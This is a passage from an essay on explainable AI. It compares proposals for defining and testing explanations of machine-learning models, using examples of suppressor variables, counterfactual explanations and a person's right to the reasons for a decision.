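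A successful interpretation must also be more understandable than the original, and testing this requires an experiment with the intended users. A researcher could give the original explanation to some of them and the new one to the rest. Erasmus and colleagues do not settle what she should measure. They concede that nobody can judge whether an interpretation succeeds without first deciding which features of an explanation provide understanding. Their definition of "interpretable" therefore depends on what "understandable" means, which they leave open. Still, it separates the effect on users from the relation between the two explanations, which researchers can check without users.

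Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". They argue that computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if all networks already were. They also argue that computer scientists usually want to understand the model, not an explanation they already have. This second objection is weaker when researchers have the network's weights, since these already supply an explanation in the sense of Erasmus and colleagues. It still applies to a rejected loan applicant, who has no weights or other explanation to start from.

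### Haufe and colleagues on stating the problem formally

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues ask for a formal definition of each problem that an explanation should solve. Researchers would first find out what users need to know and translate this into a mathematical requirement. They would then design a method to meet the requirement, analyze the method mathematically, and test it on data for which they know the correct explanation. Last, they would improve other qualities, such as robustness.

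Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions although they carry no information about the outcome by themselves. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. To put invented numbers on this, let the normal value be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the risk depend on how far the patient is above it:

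risk score = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 and an 80-year-old with 150 are both 10 above normal for their age, so they get the same score. Age has a weight of −0.5, even though age alone does not help predict the disease. A physician who reads the weight as a medical fact would conclude that old age protects against the disease.

To rule out this mistake, Haufe and colleagues use the statistical association property, which requires every feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the outcome. They report that gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all lack this property, though for Shapley values this may depend on how researchers calculate the effect of leaving a feature out. As the example shows, the weights of a simple linear model can mislead in the same way, so a model that people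 can read directly does not avoid the problem.

Removal tests do not expose it either. If a researcher replaces every patient's age with 60, the 40-year-old's score falls from 10 to 0 and the 80-year-old's rises from 10 to 20. The predictions get worse, so an attribution that marks age as important looks faithful.

That attribution describes the model faithfully, because the model does need age. It becomes false only when someone takes it as information about the disease. No single explanation serves everyone, because different people need different information, as Haufe and colleagues themselves say. A developer may want to know which features the model uses, so that she can drop the others. A physician may want to know whether the model relies on features that lack biological relevance, and a regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions.

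This is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that methods need the statistical association property for all the common purposes of explanation, including finding faults in models and identifying what to change. The developer who wants to drop unused features must keep age. A loan applicant who only wants a different decision may not care whether the feature she changes is related to repayment.

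Researchers have created tests with known answers by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans, so they know which parts of an image matter. Some methods also meet the requirement under stated conditions. One of them, Pattern, relates a linear model to each feature separately. In the blood pressure example, it would give age an importance of zero because the risk score doesn't vary with age.

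Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal requirement matches what users meant, and that artificial data can't cover every real situation. But formalizing a request can show that nobody can fulfill it. As an example, they cite work by Karimi and colleagues on finding the smallest actions that would reverse a model's decision. In general, this requires perfect knowledge of the causes at work, which people rarely have.

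### Moshkovitz and colleagues on purposes and users

In their July 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues also call for definitions but don't insist on purely mathematical ones. They say a definition should specify what the explanation explains and to whom, and should follow from what that person wants to do. They praise work on counterfactual explanations for its precise aim of finding the smallest change to the input that would change the output. A counterfactual that achieves this aim can still be useless, for instance if it requires an applicant to be younger.

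Their survey of 617 conference papers, which found user studies in only 11%, used a language model to answer 20 questions about each paper. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. Since 56% claimed to test faithfulness, at least 45% of all the papers did so without such a definition.

These figures describe what the papers claimed, not the quality of the work. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly lie between 70% and 96%. An error rate of 12% would be larger than the 11% of papers counted as having formal definitions, so that count could be well off. It is safer to conclude that such definitions are rare, because smaller samples showed them in 0% of papers from a computer vision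 conference and about 4% from a language conference.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, 24 of them in academia. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. People with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

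Another nine respondents had used only models that are interpretable by design. None reported checking correctness quantitatively, and Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute this to such models being faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would want that claim to be tested like any other claim.

Some researchers would rather build methods before developing a theory. They may argue that many existing methods are too flawed to base a theory on, or that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can consist of clear goals and evaluations for future methods, which keep researchers from wasting effort on methods that won't work. A third argument is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their methods improve because predictive performance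 rose on shared benchmarks, while research on explanations has no such clear signal.

This is a good reply to the third argument, but it shows only that the field needs a measurable goal. Just as deep learning researchers could count misclassified images without defining vision, people who build explanation methods could count the planted faults their users find without defining interpretability or even explanation.

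### Does any goal require an explanation?

All four positions are compatible with choosing a test to suit a stated purpose. They differ over whether any purpose requires an explanation that no direct test could replace. Krishnan holds that people can often achieve the aims of interpretability without interpreting anything. Erasmus and colleagues treat understanding as what people lack. Haufe and colleagues think that regulators and scientists need to know how a model uses its data, and why. Moshkovitz and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a model can be validated without explainability.

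Direct tests can disagree even about non-discrimination, which looks like the best case for them. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute in order to remove that attribute's influence from the output. Suppose an aptitude test underrates women by 5 points and the model adds 5 points for women. If an auditor changes only the stated sex, the output changes by 5 points, so the model appears to discriminate. But it appears not to discriminate if she compares men and women of equal ability, because their outputs are the same. She needs a definition of discrimination to choose between these tests. Krishnan could reply that lawyers and philosophers have worked on that definition for much longer than anyone has worked on "interpretable". The auditor may also want to know why the model adds the 5 points, but she could find out by comparing test results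 with later performance at work, without examining the model's internals.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness depends on faults that nobody has thought of. These are a harder case because nobody can write a direct test for them. But the post-hoc methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested didn't reliably detect such faults either, so current methods may be unable to find them.

The clearest case is a person who is entitled to reasons. Beisbart and Räz discuss the EU's data protection regulation of 2016, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". They think this right arguably aims more at justification than at scientific explanation, but that giving reasons still requires explaining the decision to some extent. A lender can't satisfy such a right by proving that its model is fair, because the applicant is entitled to reasons even for a fair denial.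 A US lender also can't offer a sound justification that played no part in the decision, because its notice has to describe the factors it actually considered.

Scientific curiosity also sometimes requires an explanation. A doctor who wants to understand melanoma may not need to understand the network that detects it. Beisbart and Räz report Sullivan's argument that uncertainty about how the model relates to the disease is often what limits the doctor's understanding. But a researcher who asks how a network adds numbers on a clock wants to know the mechanism, and no test of the network's answers can replace that knowledge. The researcher and the loan applicant both need someone to define a correct explanation before testing one, but they need different definitions. The applicant doesn't need the mechanism, as long as the notice gives the factors that counted against her.
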